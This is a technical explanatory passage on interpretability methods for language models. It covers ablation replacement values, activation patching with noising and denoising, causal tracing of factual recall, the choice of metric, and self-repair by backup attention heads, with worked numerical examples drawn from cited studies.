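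In a second experiment, Li and Janson studied factual recall in GPT-2 XL, a larger model, with prompts like "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". Earlier researchers had obscured the subject by adding random noise to its tokens, then restored the original activations a few layers at a time and measured how much of the right answer's probability returned. Li and Janson replaced the subject's tokens with an optimised constant. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last token then recovered 42.6% of the lost probability, while no group of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with the noise method. For groups centred on layers 15 to 23, the average recovery was 7.0% with noise and 1.7% with the constant. The optimised constant thus showed more clearly which layers are relevant.

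Optimal ablation has limits, some of which Li and Janson acknowledge. Spoofing can remain if every possible value of the component conveys something definite. The search might also find a constant that triggers a mechanism the model doesn't normally use for the task, though they think this is unlikely when the task is complex. The method also excludes constant offsets by design. If "Mary" were the right answer to every prompt, a constant that always favoured "Mary" could replace a name mover with almost no loss in performance, even if the model's preference for "Mary" came entirely from that head. A component with a low score carries little useful information about which prompt the model was given, but it may still contribute a lot to the metric.

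The choice of replacement doesn't always matter this much. In Mark Oskin's *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when Oskin removed the components his method had identified as necessary for a prediction. But when he kept only those components and replaced everything else, 33% of predictions survived under zero ablation and 3% under resampling.

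### Activations outside the normal range

The main objection to ablation is that the replacement may be unlike any activation the later layers received in training. The change in the metric would then reflect how the network responds to an unfamiliar input, and might have little to do with what the component normally contributes. For example, zeroing the registers changed the last layer's attention patterns more than a hundred times as much as replacing the registers with their average did, by a standard measure of the difference between distributions.

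Resampling real activations can still produce a combination of values that never occurs naturally, even though each value does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove this with a simple case in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a layer's activation has two coordinates, and its natural values fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from the first point and the second from the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. The same can happen whenever a researcher resamples one neuron and leaves the rest of its layer alone.

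Grant and colleagues also found that three other kinds of intervention, including reconstruction by a sparse autoencoder, produced activations that diverged from natural ones. They did not measure this divergence for the four ablations above.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, did measure where zero, mean and resample ablation land. They used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise identical. For a neuron that helps the model tell them apart, they define the "dose" of a replacement value v as

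dose(v) = 2(m − v) / Δ

where m is the midpoint of the neuron's two activations on the pair, and Δ is its activation on the other statement minus its activation on the current one. The neuron's own activation has a dose of +1 and its activation on the other statement a dose of −1, so anything between them is within the pair's natural range. With the values from the earlier example, 3.1 and 2.9, the midpoint is 3 and the mean has a dose of 0. Zero has a dose of 30 in size, far outside the range.

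In their data, mean ablation was close to neutral on average but not on every pair. When a pair's two activations were nearly equal, Δ was tiny and the dose reached 5.1. Resampling from a balanced set of true and false statements left the signal alone about half the time and reversed it about half the time. However, each dose is relative to a single pair, so a large dose may still set the neuron to a value that is ordinary on other prompts.

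Li and Janson note that the activations inside a network are so closely related that almost any intervention produces a combination that would never arise naturally. Grant and colleagues call such a divergence from natural activations harmless if it doesn't affect what later layers compute, and pernicious if it activates normally dormant pathways. A pernicious divergence can make an experiment give the expected answer for the wrong reason.

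Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested whether researchers could detect this. They added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small and three larger models. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts and became active only when an intervention pushed later activations out of their normal range. They then ran 1.4 million interventions, mostly forms of activation patching. Because they could switch the hidden pathways off, they knew which successful interventions depended on those pathways.

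Two common measures of how far an altered activation was from natural ones were poor at identifying interventions that worked through a hidden pathway. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", they did worse than guessing in all four models, because those interventions tended to be *closer* to natural activations. Liu and Chen had more success when they reran the model with every later neuron held within its range on ordinary prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This test worked well when the hidden pathway drove individual neurons out of range, but it was unreliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was abnormal. Adjusting for combinations helped in some models but not all.

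In the unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30% on one grammar task for one method that optimises its interventions. Ordinary patching therefore seems fairly safe from the kind of error this test can detect. Liu and Chen did not test zero or mean ablation, and zero ablation is more likely than patching to move a component far from its usual values.

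Grant and colleagues add a penalty that keeps altered activations close to natural ones, but it works only with methods that learn their interventions, so it can't help with a fixed value such as zero. Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, train a diffusion model on a language model's activations and use it to make altered activations more realistic. Liu and Chen's results suggest that this may not be enough, since an activation can look natural where the researcher changes it and still set off an abnormal process later. For a plain ablation, the easiest safeguard is to repeat it with several replacement values. An effect that appears only under zero ablation, like that of the registers, is probably an offset or a disruption.

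### Damage to other tasks and neighbouring heads

Even an accurate ablation can reveal little about the task. If a model needs a component for nearly everything it does, removing it will damage performance on IOI along with everything else. To show that an effect is specific, researchers check whether ablating neighbouring components has the same effect and whether the original ablation also damages unrelated tasks.

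Huang made both checks on the five copying heads. The first compared them with other heads from the same layers. Removing one of these other heads lowered the log probability of the right word by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.412 for the selected heads, and none of 1,000 random draws matched the selected five. So the effect depends on which heads in a layer are removed.

The heads did less well on the second check, because removing them also lowered the log probability of the right answer to the additions, by about 0.27. The extra damage to copying was only 0.139, and about 8% of random sets of heads had at least as large a difference. In a rerun with 500 examples, the extra damage shrank to 0.056, and about 27% of random sets matched it. Arithmetic is a weak comparison, since GPT-2 small can't do the additions. But the list of heads is also odd for a copying task. Four of the five are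 in the first two layers, and none is among the four heads that Wang and colleagues classed as induction heads, the type known for continuing repeated sequences. Some of the five may do general early processing that many tasks need.

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested specificity more broadly, with six tasks, including IOI, addition and science questions, and five models. They used two automated methods to score components and built a circuit for each task from those that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 prompts. Then they zeroed each circuit and measured accuracy on every task. Their measure of specificity is

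specificity gap = accuracy lost from removing the task's own circuit − average accuracy lost from removing another task's circuit

When the circuits consisted of attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing the circuit for an unrelated task. The gap was 0.7 percentage points with one scoring method and 5.4 with the other. When the circuits consisted of individual MLP neurons, the gaps were 29.4 and 26.8 points. IOI was an exception, because removing its neuron circuit didn't change accuracy on IOI. Li and Subramani report that their conclusions also hold under mean ablation.

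The larger components have low specificity because the circuits overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the scoring methods put 17 components in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Attention heads alone may be more specific. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing five heads chosen for a task substantially reduced performance on that task and left general language ability largely intact. Heads chosen with one set of maths problems also mattered for another set. But some models had a few "universal" heads that affected several tasks.

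If removing set A harms IOI but not addition, the result is still not conclusive, because IOI may be so fragile that any damage would disrupt it. Neuropsychologists address this problem by looking for a double dissociation. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) applies the same standard to networks, where removing A must selectively impair one task and removing a second set, B, must selectively impair the other. Fragility can't explain both results, since each task survives an ablation that harms the other. A double dissociation would show that the two tasks depend at least partly on different components, although they could still share many others.

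Nobody seems to have run this test on the original IOI circuit. The Mechanistic Validity framework's *Case Study* of the circuit includes a table for removing each of three circuits and measuring the effect on four tasks, but only one of its twelve cells is filled in. That cell wrongly lists an 87% drop, when 87% is the share of the logit difference that the circuit preserves.

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) comes closer to a double dissociation. It distinguishes heads that copy exact tokens from heads that copy a word's meaning, and reports the effect of mean-ablating each group. In two Llama models, removing the token-copying heads largely spared translation, synonyms and antonyms, and removing the meaning-copying heads largely spared the copying of nonsense tokens. The separation was less clean in OLMo-2, where removing the meaning-copying heads also harmed nonsense copying,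 and in Pythia, where removing the token-copying heads also harmed the tasks that depend on meaning. Pythia was trained on much less text than the others, which may be why the two abilities were still partly dependent on the same heads.

Individual neurons show a similar separation between whole areas of ability. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 46 tasks and six models. Each experiment replaced the activations of the 0.1% of neurons most important to one task. Neurons chosen for a language task were the most selective: replacing them reduced performance by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other areas. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results.

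## Copying activations between runs: activation patching

Activation patching can test whether the model needs a particular part of the information a component carries about the prompt. The researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one chosen respect, copies a component's activation from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes. Ablation can't isolate that part because it removes all the information the component carried. Resample ablation also copies activations from another prompt, but one chosen at random.

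### Three runs and a recovery score

The TransformerLens demo contains a pair of IOI prompts that differ in a single word:

- Clean: "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to"
- Corrupted: "When John and Mary went to the shops, Mary gave the bag to"

Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, a post about estimating patching effects from gradients, uses almost the same pair of prompts. The corrupted prompt is a normal sentence, but researchers call it corrupted because "Mary" is no longer the right answer.

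A basic experiment takes three runs:

1. Clean run: run the model on the clean prompt, record the metric and save the activations.
2. Corrupted run: run the model on the corrupted prompt and record the same metric.
3. Patched run: run the model on the corrupted prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Let the later layers recompute, and record the metric.

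The metric is logit(Mary) − logit(John) in all three runs. GPT-2 small scores 3.337 on the clean prompt. On the corrupted prompt it prefers "John", the right answer there, by 3.202, so the metric is −3.202. Suppose that patching one head raises this to −1.240 (an invented figure). The recovery score expresses the change as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs:

recovery = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

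recovery = (−1.240 + 3.202) / (3.337 + 3.202) = 0.30

A score of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a score of 1 means it restored the whole clean preference. The score is negative if the patch moves the output further from the clean run, and it exceeds 1 if the patch pushes the preference past its clean value. To map all the heads in GPT-2 small, the researcher repeats the third run for each of the 144 heads. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest starting with something coarser, such as the residual stream at each layer and position, then moving to single heads and finally single edges.

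The two prompts should have the same number of tokens. Otherwise, a patch at a given position could copy the activation for one word onto an unrelated word. Both of these prompts have 15 tokens, counting a marker at the start, so the second " John" in one lines up with the second " Mary" in the other.

A recovery score near 0.5 is suspicious with a pair like this, because damage that flattens the model's predictions gives a logit difference of 0 and a score of 0.49. *How to Think About Activation Patching*, an excerpt from Nanda's post, warns about this. The problem is smaller with factual prompts. If a patch from "The Eiffel Tower is in" to "The Colosseum is in" clearly raises the logit for "Paris", general damage is an unlikely cause, since Paris is only one of many cities. The log probability of "Paris" is less reliable, because it also rises whenever the logit for "Rome" falls sharply.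 The post suggests comparing "Paris" with a third city, such as "Berlin".

### The corrupted prompt sets the question

Patching can only locate components whose activations differ between the two prompts. On both John and Mary prompts, GPT-2 small has to detect that the text is English, that this is the second clause and that a name should come next. Components that do this work have much the same output in both runs, so copying it from one run to the other changes almost nothing. This is the main attraction of the method, because a researcher can isolate one part of a behaviour without understanding the rest. But a component can therefore be essential to IOI and still score 0. For example, patching would miss a head that only signalled the repetition, as would mean ablation over IOI sentences.

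Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to corrupt an IOI prompt. The table gives five of them for a clean prompt with the names "John and Mary … John".

| Names in the corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt | What patching can locate |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names, but not the pattern of repetition | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Mary | Which name is repeated | Both the name and the position of the right answer |
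| Mary and John … Mary | The right answer, but not its position | The name of the right answer, but not its position |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name is repeated | Components that respond to repetition |
| Alice and Bob … Charlie | The names and the repetition | All of the above |

The choice of corrupted prompt can determine whether an experiment detects the best-known IOI heads. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) changed the name in the second clause to the other name, as in the pair above, and patched the heads one at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. With the logit difference as the metric, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads but only one of the three name movers. When they corrupted the two names in the first clause instead,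 they detected all three name movers in almost every version of the experiment.

*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (Wessel, 2026) uses the same principle to separate the stages of a task. Wessel gave models examples of three-token patterns that follow either the rule ABA or ABB, and asked for the last token of a new pattern. Wessel located heads that track the rule by patching between prompts with different rules but the same answer, and heads that retrieve the answer token by patching between prompts with the same rule but different answers. Wessel notes that contrasting the rules may miss components that both rules rely on.

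### Noising and denoising

Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is called denoising, and a high score means the patch restored the behaviour. Noising copies corrupted activations into a clean run to see what behaviour is disrupted. Its effect can be measured on the same scale, as the share of the gap lost, (clean − patched) / (clean − corrupted).

Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that the two directions of patching are not symmetric. Suppose components A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt, and a component C combines their outputs to produce the answer. In an AND circuit, C outputs 1 only if A and B are both 1. In an OR circuit, C outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1.

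| Patch | State of A and B | Output of the AND circuit | Output of the OR circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise A | 0 and 1 | 0: behaviour breaks | 1: no change |
| Noise B | 1 and 0 | 0: behaviour breaks | 1: no change |
| Noise both | 0 and 0 | 0: behaviour breaks | 0: behaviour breaks |
| Denoise A | 1 and 0 | 0: no change | 1: behaviour returns |
| Denoise B | 0 and 1 | 0: no change | 1: behaviour returns |
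| Denoise both | 1 and 1 | 1: behaviour returns | 1: behaviour returns |

Noising A leaves this circuit in the same state as denoising B. The conclusions differ because the baseline is a working model for noising and a broken one for denoising.

Denoising single components finds C in the AND circuit but misses A and B, and noising single components misses A and B in the OR circuit. Patching components in pairs would find A and B in both circuits, but GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, and larger groups are far more numerous. Real transformers contain both structures. A head that depends on both an earlier head's output and something else behaves like part of an AND circuit, while parallel heads that do the same job behave like an OR circuit.

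Noising therefore tests necessity. If it breaks the behaviour, the component's clean activation was necessary, at least compared with the corrupted one. If the behaviour survives, the component may still matter, because another component may be able to produce the behaviour without it. Denoising tests sufficiency. If it restores the behaviour, the clean activation was sufficient in that corrupted run, which still contained everything the two prompts have in common. If the behaviour doesn't return, the component may be one of several that are needed together.

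Heimersheim and Nanda use an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" to warn against misreading "sufficient". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising finds the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words, while denoising finds only the neuron. The neuron's activation in the clean run already reflects the head's work, so the denoising result doesn't show that the neuron can do the task by itself. The later a component is, the more work from earlier components its clean activation can include.

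Denoising is uninformative in the extreme case where a researcher replaces the entire residual stream at some layer, at every position. The later layers then receive exactly what they received in the clean run and must give the clean output, so the recovery score is 1 at every layer of any ordinary transformer.

Wessel tested denoising on Gemma 2-2B, using randomly chosen heads as a control. Given only the first two tokens of a pattern and no examples, the model followed the ABA rule 1% of the time. Copying in the activations of 16 of its 208 heads from a run with ten ABA examples raised this to 56%, while patching randomly chosen heads gave less than 1%. Activations from a run with ABB examples raised the rate at which the model followed the ABB rule on the same prompt from 8% to 73%. Patching only the nine retrieval heads, which come last in the proposed circuit, gave 18% on ABA, so the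 full patch did more than deliver a finished answer through those heads.

With the John and Mary pair, a single patched run counts as both noising and denoising. Copying an activation from the clean prompt into the corrupted one denoises the preference for "Mary" and noises the preference for "John". The result is evidence of sufficiency or necessity depending on which preference the researcher wants to explain. Nanda finds the distinction easier to think about with a corrupted prompt like "John and Mary … Charlie", where the model doesn't need to do IOI.

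### Causal tracing of factual recall

The best-known early use of denoising is an attempt to find where a model recalls facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied a method they called causal tracing to 1,000 statements that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, could complete correctly. These were statements like "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

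Meng and colleagues corrupted the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") with random noise instead of writing a second prompt. The noise had three times the standard deviation of ordinary token embeddings, and they repeated each corrupted run with ten different noise samples. The right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.47% in the corrupted run. They report this drop, the total effect, as 18.6 percentage points. Li and Janson later compared this noise method with an optimised constant.

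They then restored one vector of the residual stream at a time, for every layer and position. Two regions stood out. One was at the end of the prompt in the last layers, which is unsurprising because the model makes its prediction from there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, several words before the answer. Restoring the vector at layer 15 there recovered 8.7 points, nearly half the total effect. (An appendix gives an average probability of 15.0% for what seems to be the same restoration, which would be a recovery of only 6.5 points.)

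The vector at layer 15 contains the outputs of all the earlier layers, so this result doesn't show which components matter. To find out, Meng and colleagues restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention layers separately. At the last subject token, the MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. Near the end of the prompt, attention was more important.

In a further test, they restored the stream at a given layer but froze the later MLP blocks at that token in their corrupted state. Restoring the lowest layers then had almost no effect, while restoring higher layers worked nearly as well as before. Freezing attention instead didn't produce this pattern. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers look up facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. They then edited facts by changing the weights of one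 of these MLP blocks.

The location is approximate because Meng and colleagues restored ten consecutive layers at once and reported each result at the middle of the ten. They did this because restoring a single MLP block usually had a negligible effect. Some prompts also differ from the average. When the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, for example, the decisive token was "Windows", not the end of the name.

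Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring a window of layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. For windows of three, five and ten layers, the joint effect at its peak was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum. Restoring single layers produced only a weak peak, around layer 15. Layers in a window may do something together that none does alone, and restoring them all also keeps corrupted information from re-entering between them. A peak found by restoring a window is therefore evidence about the whole window and shouldn't be credited to the layer at its centre. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first.

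### Noise or swapped tokens

Meng and colleagues found similar patterns with several kinds of noise, although noise that was too weak barely lowered the probability of the right answer. They also found broadly similar results in two larger models. Instead of adding noise, Zhang and Nanda swapped in another real subject, as in "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". They built 145 such pairs from the facts in the original dataset and restored five MLP blocks at a time in GPT-2 XL.

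Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16. With swapped subjects, the peak largely disappeared, whichever metric Zhang and Nanda used. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. They don't claim that the original peak is an illusion, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swapping tokens gave the sharper result. But the evidence that a narrow band of layers recalls facts depends heavily on how the input is corrupted.

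Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model in ways unrelated to the missing information, and the IOI task provides some evidence. On clean prompts, the name mover heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When they swapped the name in the second clause, the heads kept the same attention pattern with the two names' roles reversed. When they added noise to that name instead, the heads split their attention, with 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the other.

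Zhang and Nanda then restored the clean values of the S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers. The recovery score was 1.04 with swapped names but only 0.49 with noise, so the same heads look sufficient in only one of the two experiments. Noise also made head 0.10 appear to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps with IOI by detecting the repeated name. That head is in the first layer, so it receives the noisy embeddings directly.

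Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens wherever possible, and Heimersheim and Nanda agree. Noise is still an option when no suitable substitute has the same number of tokens.

### Probability or logit difference

The choice of metric can also change where an effect appears. In experiments with swapped subjects, Zhang and Nanda compared the summed effects of MLP patches at the last subject token with those at the middle subject tokens. The total at the last token was 4.33 times as large when measured by the probability of the right answer, but only 1.22 times as large when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger total effect by logit difference. The last subject token therefore stands out much more when effects are measured by probability, the metric Meng and colleagues used.

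Measuring a patch's effect by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. With the second-clause name swapped, the probability of "Mary" in the corrupted run was about 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that. Patching in head 11.10, one of the two negative name movers, lowered it by 0.022, but the threshold for detection was 0.027, nearly the full amount possible. The logit difference has no lower bound, and both negative name movers were detectable with it. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and neither negative head was detectable by probability.

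Heimersheim and Nanda advise calculating several metrics, which takes little extra compute once the model has run, and trusting the logit difference most when the metrics disagree.

### When patching and ablation disagree

Two 2026 studies report components that look important under patching but less important under ablation, or the reverse. In both studies, the patching and ablation tests are less comparable than they first appear.

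*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) examines what happens when all the labelled examples in a prompt have the same label. After eight examples labelled "cat", Pythia-1B, a small open model, answered "cat" even when the description fitted a dog, which Liu calls fixation. The control prompts asked the same question after examples with balanced labels. Liu copied attention heads' outputs from the control run into the fixated run and measured how much of the gap between the two runs' probabilities of "dog" this closed.

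| Heads patched | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 10.5 | 16.7% |
| 10.5, 8.0 | 39.1% |
| 10.5, 8.0, 7.2, 10.4 | 87.6% |
| These four and four more | 129.8% |

Liu also zeroed heads in the fixated run, and the probability of "dog" stayed near zero. The paper concludes that four heads are sufficient but not necessary, because other pathways compensate when those heads are removed.

However, the heads in the two tests don't seem to be the same. According to the paper, the zeroed heads were chosen for their direct contribution to the logits, and the heads it names on that basis are 10.5 and 11.2. Only 10.5 is among the four heads in the patching test, but the discussion describes the ablation as if it had removed all four. Zeroing 10.5 and 11.2 can't show that 8.0, 7.2 and 10.4 are unnecessary.

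When Liu replaced the four heads' fixated activations with control activations, most of the fixation went away. The control activations were therefore sufficient to restore most of the probability of "dog", and the fixated activations were necessary for fixation at full strength, compared with the control ones. So "sufficient but not necessary" would be the wrong description even if the heads matched. Zeroing also tests necessity, but with a different replacement value. It removes a head's push towards "cat" without supplying the control run's push towards "dog". Zeroing also reduced accuracy on the control prompts, which suggests that these heads promote labels in general. To test whether the four heads are sufficient for fixation, a researcher would copy their activations from the fixated run into the control run and see whether the model starts answering "cat".

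The other case comes from TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied the attention that combines a table's columns, which has three heads in each of 18 layers. In one dataset, the target was a × b + c, where a, b and c are columns of random numbers. For head 2, ablation had its largest effect in layer 0 (0.076 standard deviations) and patching in layer 6 (0.228). Gupta and colleagues describe the head as most necessary in layer 0 and most restorable in layer 6. For the other two heads, both tests peaked in layers 12 and 13.

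In an ordinary transformer, heads with the same number in different layers are separate components with separate weights. If that holds here, ablation singles out head 0.2 and patching singles out head 6.2. These results are compatible. Many later computations may depend on head 0.2, but restoring it alone leaves their other inputs corrupted, as in an AND circuit. Head 6.2 comes later, so its clean activation can carry the results of earlier computations. Ablation also removes everything a head contributes, while patching traces only what the corruption changed.

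Gupta and colleagues also report that replacing the whole residual stream recovered about 100% of the prediction at every layer, and they take this as consistent with a highly distributed representation. But replacing the whole stream guarantees this result however the information is distributed.

On a second dataset, where the target was the square of the sum of 50 columns, some patches had negative scores. Inserting the clean activation of head 1 in layer 17 moved the prediction away from the clean one by 25.5% of the gap. Gupta and colleagues suggest that by this depth the two runs have diverged so much that a clean activation disrupts the corrupted computation instead of repairing it.

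Gupta and colleagues also tried corrupting this dataset by replacing columns with random values. The changes mostly cancelled out in the average, leaving a gap of only about −0.05 between the clean and corrupted predictions, compared with −1.81 when they shifted ten columns in the same direction. Dividing by such a small gap produced some large recovery scores, but they discarded these results because the peaks moved when the random seed changed.

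## Backup components and causes that ablation misses

The result of an ablation depends on how the rest of the network changes in response. For example, removing all three name movers from GPT-2 small lowers its logit difference by only 5%, which understates their importance.

### Direct and total effects

Suppose a head adds 3 to the logit difference. When a researcher removes it, a later head that had been adding nothing starts to add 2, so the logit difference falls by only 1. The first head's direct effect is 3, the amount it writes into the output itself. Its total effect is 1, the change in the output after later components have reacted. The missing 2 is self-repair, which Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define as

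self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

In the example this is (−1) − (−3) = 2. Rushing and Nanda apply the formula to the logit of the correct next token, but it works the same way for a logit difference.

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect. To measure the direct effect, the researcher stops later components from reacting:

1. Run the intact model and save every component's output.
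2. Run it again with the head ablated, overwriting the output of every later component with its saved value.
3. Keep the scaling factor of the last normalisation step at its value from the intact run.
4. Compare the two logit differences.

The backup head now stays at 0, and the logit difference falls by the full 3. Zero ablation doesn't require the second run. The final residual stream is a sum, so the researcher can divide the head's output by the saved scaling factor and multiply the result by the matrix that produces the logits.

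Studies differ in which parts of the model they freeze. Wang and colleagues let the MLP blocks and the normalisation recompute in their path patching, so their "direct" effects include routes through MLP blocks.

### Three ways for an effect to disappear

Self-repair can come from a backup component that acts only after damage, or from a later component that had been suppressing the signal and stops when the signal disappears. An ablation can also have no visible effect because two components do the same work at once, as in an OR circuit. In the table, A is the ablated head.

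| Case | Intact model | After removing A | Total effect of A | Direct effect of A | Self-repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | A adds 3, B adds 0 | B adds 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Suppression | A adds 3, B subtracts 2 | B adds 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Same work at once | A and B both signal to C, which adds 3 if it receives either signal | C still adds 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Backup and suppression give identical numbers in the last three columns, so a researcher has to look at what B does in the intact model to tell them apart.

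How to interpret the ablation depends on whether the model has a backup or suppression. With a backup, the intact model's whole preference of 3 comes from A, so the total effect of 1 badly understates A's contribution. With suppression, the intact model's preference is only 1, and removing A eliminates it. The total effect then fairly measures what A achieves, and the direct effect overstates it.

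Measuring direct effects doesn't help either when A and B perform the same function at the same time, because both affect the output only through C. If they wrote to the output directly, their contributions would add up, and removing either one would visibly change the output.

### The backup name movers

After removing the three name movers, Wang and colleagues repeated their search for heads that affect the logits directly. They labelled eight heads as backups, choosing those with an effect above 2% that did not already belong to another group. These heads behave differently from one another in the intact model. Heads 9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10 behave much like name movers, 10.2 and 11.9 attend to both names equally and copy both, and 11.2 favours the wrong name. The label "backup" therefore describes what the heads do after the removal and doesn't imply that they share a function before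 it.

The negative name movers lowered the logit difference less than before, and one of them, head 10.7, began to raise it. Self-repair in IOI therefore comes partly from backup heads and partly from weaker suppression by the negative name movers.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the same takeover on their own IOI prompts in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups, already 0.57 in the intact model, rose to 1.68. Removing the name movers while freezing the backups at their intact outputs lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57. This confirms that the backups' reaction matters, but 0.57 is only about half of the 1.11 they had added, so other components presumably made up part of the difference.

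Wang and colleagues guessed that the model learned to compensate because of dropout, a training technique that randomly sets some activations to zero. Training this way favors models that don't depend on any single part.

### The Hydra effect

Self-repair does not require dropout. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found it in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that DeepMind had trained without dropout.

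They gave the model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured the logit of the model's top answer. They then ablated each attention layer and each MLP block in turn, replacing its activations with ones from 15 other prompts. In most layers and on most prompts, ablation lowered the logit by less than the layer's direct effect on it. The drop should have been at least as large as the direct effect, because ablation also deprives later layers of information they might use.

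To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared every later layer's direct effect before and after each ablation. When they removed attention layer 18 on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more, and most other attention layers hardly changed. Many later MLP blocks that had been lowering the top answer's logit now lowered it less. The response was strongest in the middle layers, where the two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

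Damage and response were most closely related at layer 23 of 32, where the response explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' changes. But almost all of the response there came from MLP blocks reducing their suppression. Changes in attention played a larger part in the earlier layers, so the image of new heads growing fits those layers better.

McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers on one kind of prompt and held the normalisation factor fixed when calculating direct effects. Their results therefore do not show how single heads behave on ordinary text or whether normalisation itself hides damage.

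### Single heads and normalisation

Rushing and Nanda resample-ablated individual heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, the model's training text, and repeated the experiment in other models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For each head, they focused on the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

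Even heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B showed self-repair. In that model the attention heads and the MLP block of a layer run side by side, so no head or MLP block comes after the last layer's heads. Only the final normalisation step does. It divides the residual stream by a factor S that is proportional to the stream's length. Heads that promote the right token tend to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing one usually shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller factor, S′, and everything that remains counts for more:

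change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the right token has a logit of 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes S/S′ equal to 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, which is less than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has reacted. This affects a logit difference less, because the difference is usually much smaller than the logit itself. With the average IOI logit difference of 3.56, the same 2% would restore only about 0.07.

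For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, the ratio was above 1 on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalisation restored an average of about 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap extreme values to get a usable average. In places they call it a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They recommend freezing the normalisation factor during an ablation, or at least avoiding zero ablation.

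They also traced the suppression by MLP blocks to individual neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP block, a single neuron often made up for a tenth or more of a removed head's direct effect. But the neurons involved differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the ten largest contributors to the repair on more than 16% of the tokens studied.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model can repair damage it never meets in normal use because several heads may be able to do the same job, such as copying a name, and the earliest one to do it also signals that the job is done. If that head is missing, so is the signal, and a later head does the job instead. As evidence, they gave the IOI backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally receive, and the backups began to copy names. However, induction heads and heads that attend to the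 previous token don't seem to have backups, so the idea can't hold for every task.

In their view, self-repair is a limited threat to the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so even greatly underestimating a component's importance seldom changes which ones a researcher keeps. This is reassuring on average, but a narrow task can be an exception, as the 5% figure for the name movers shows.

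### A backup or a standing opposition?

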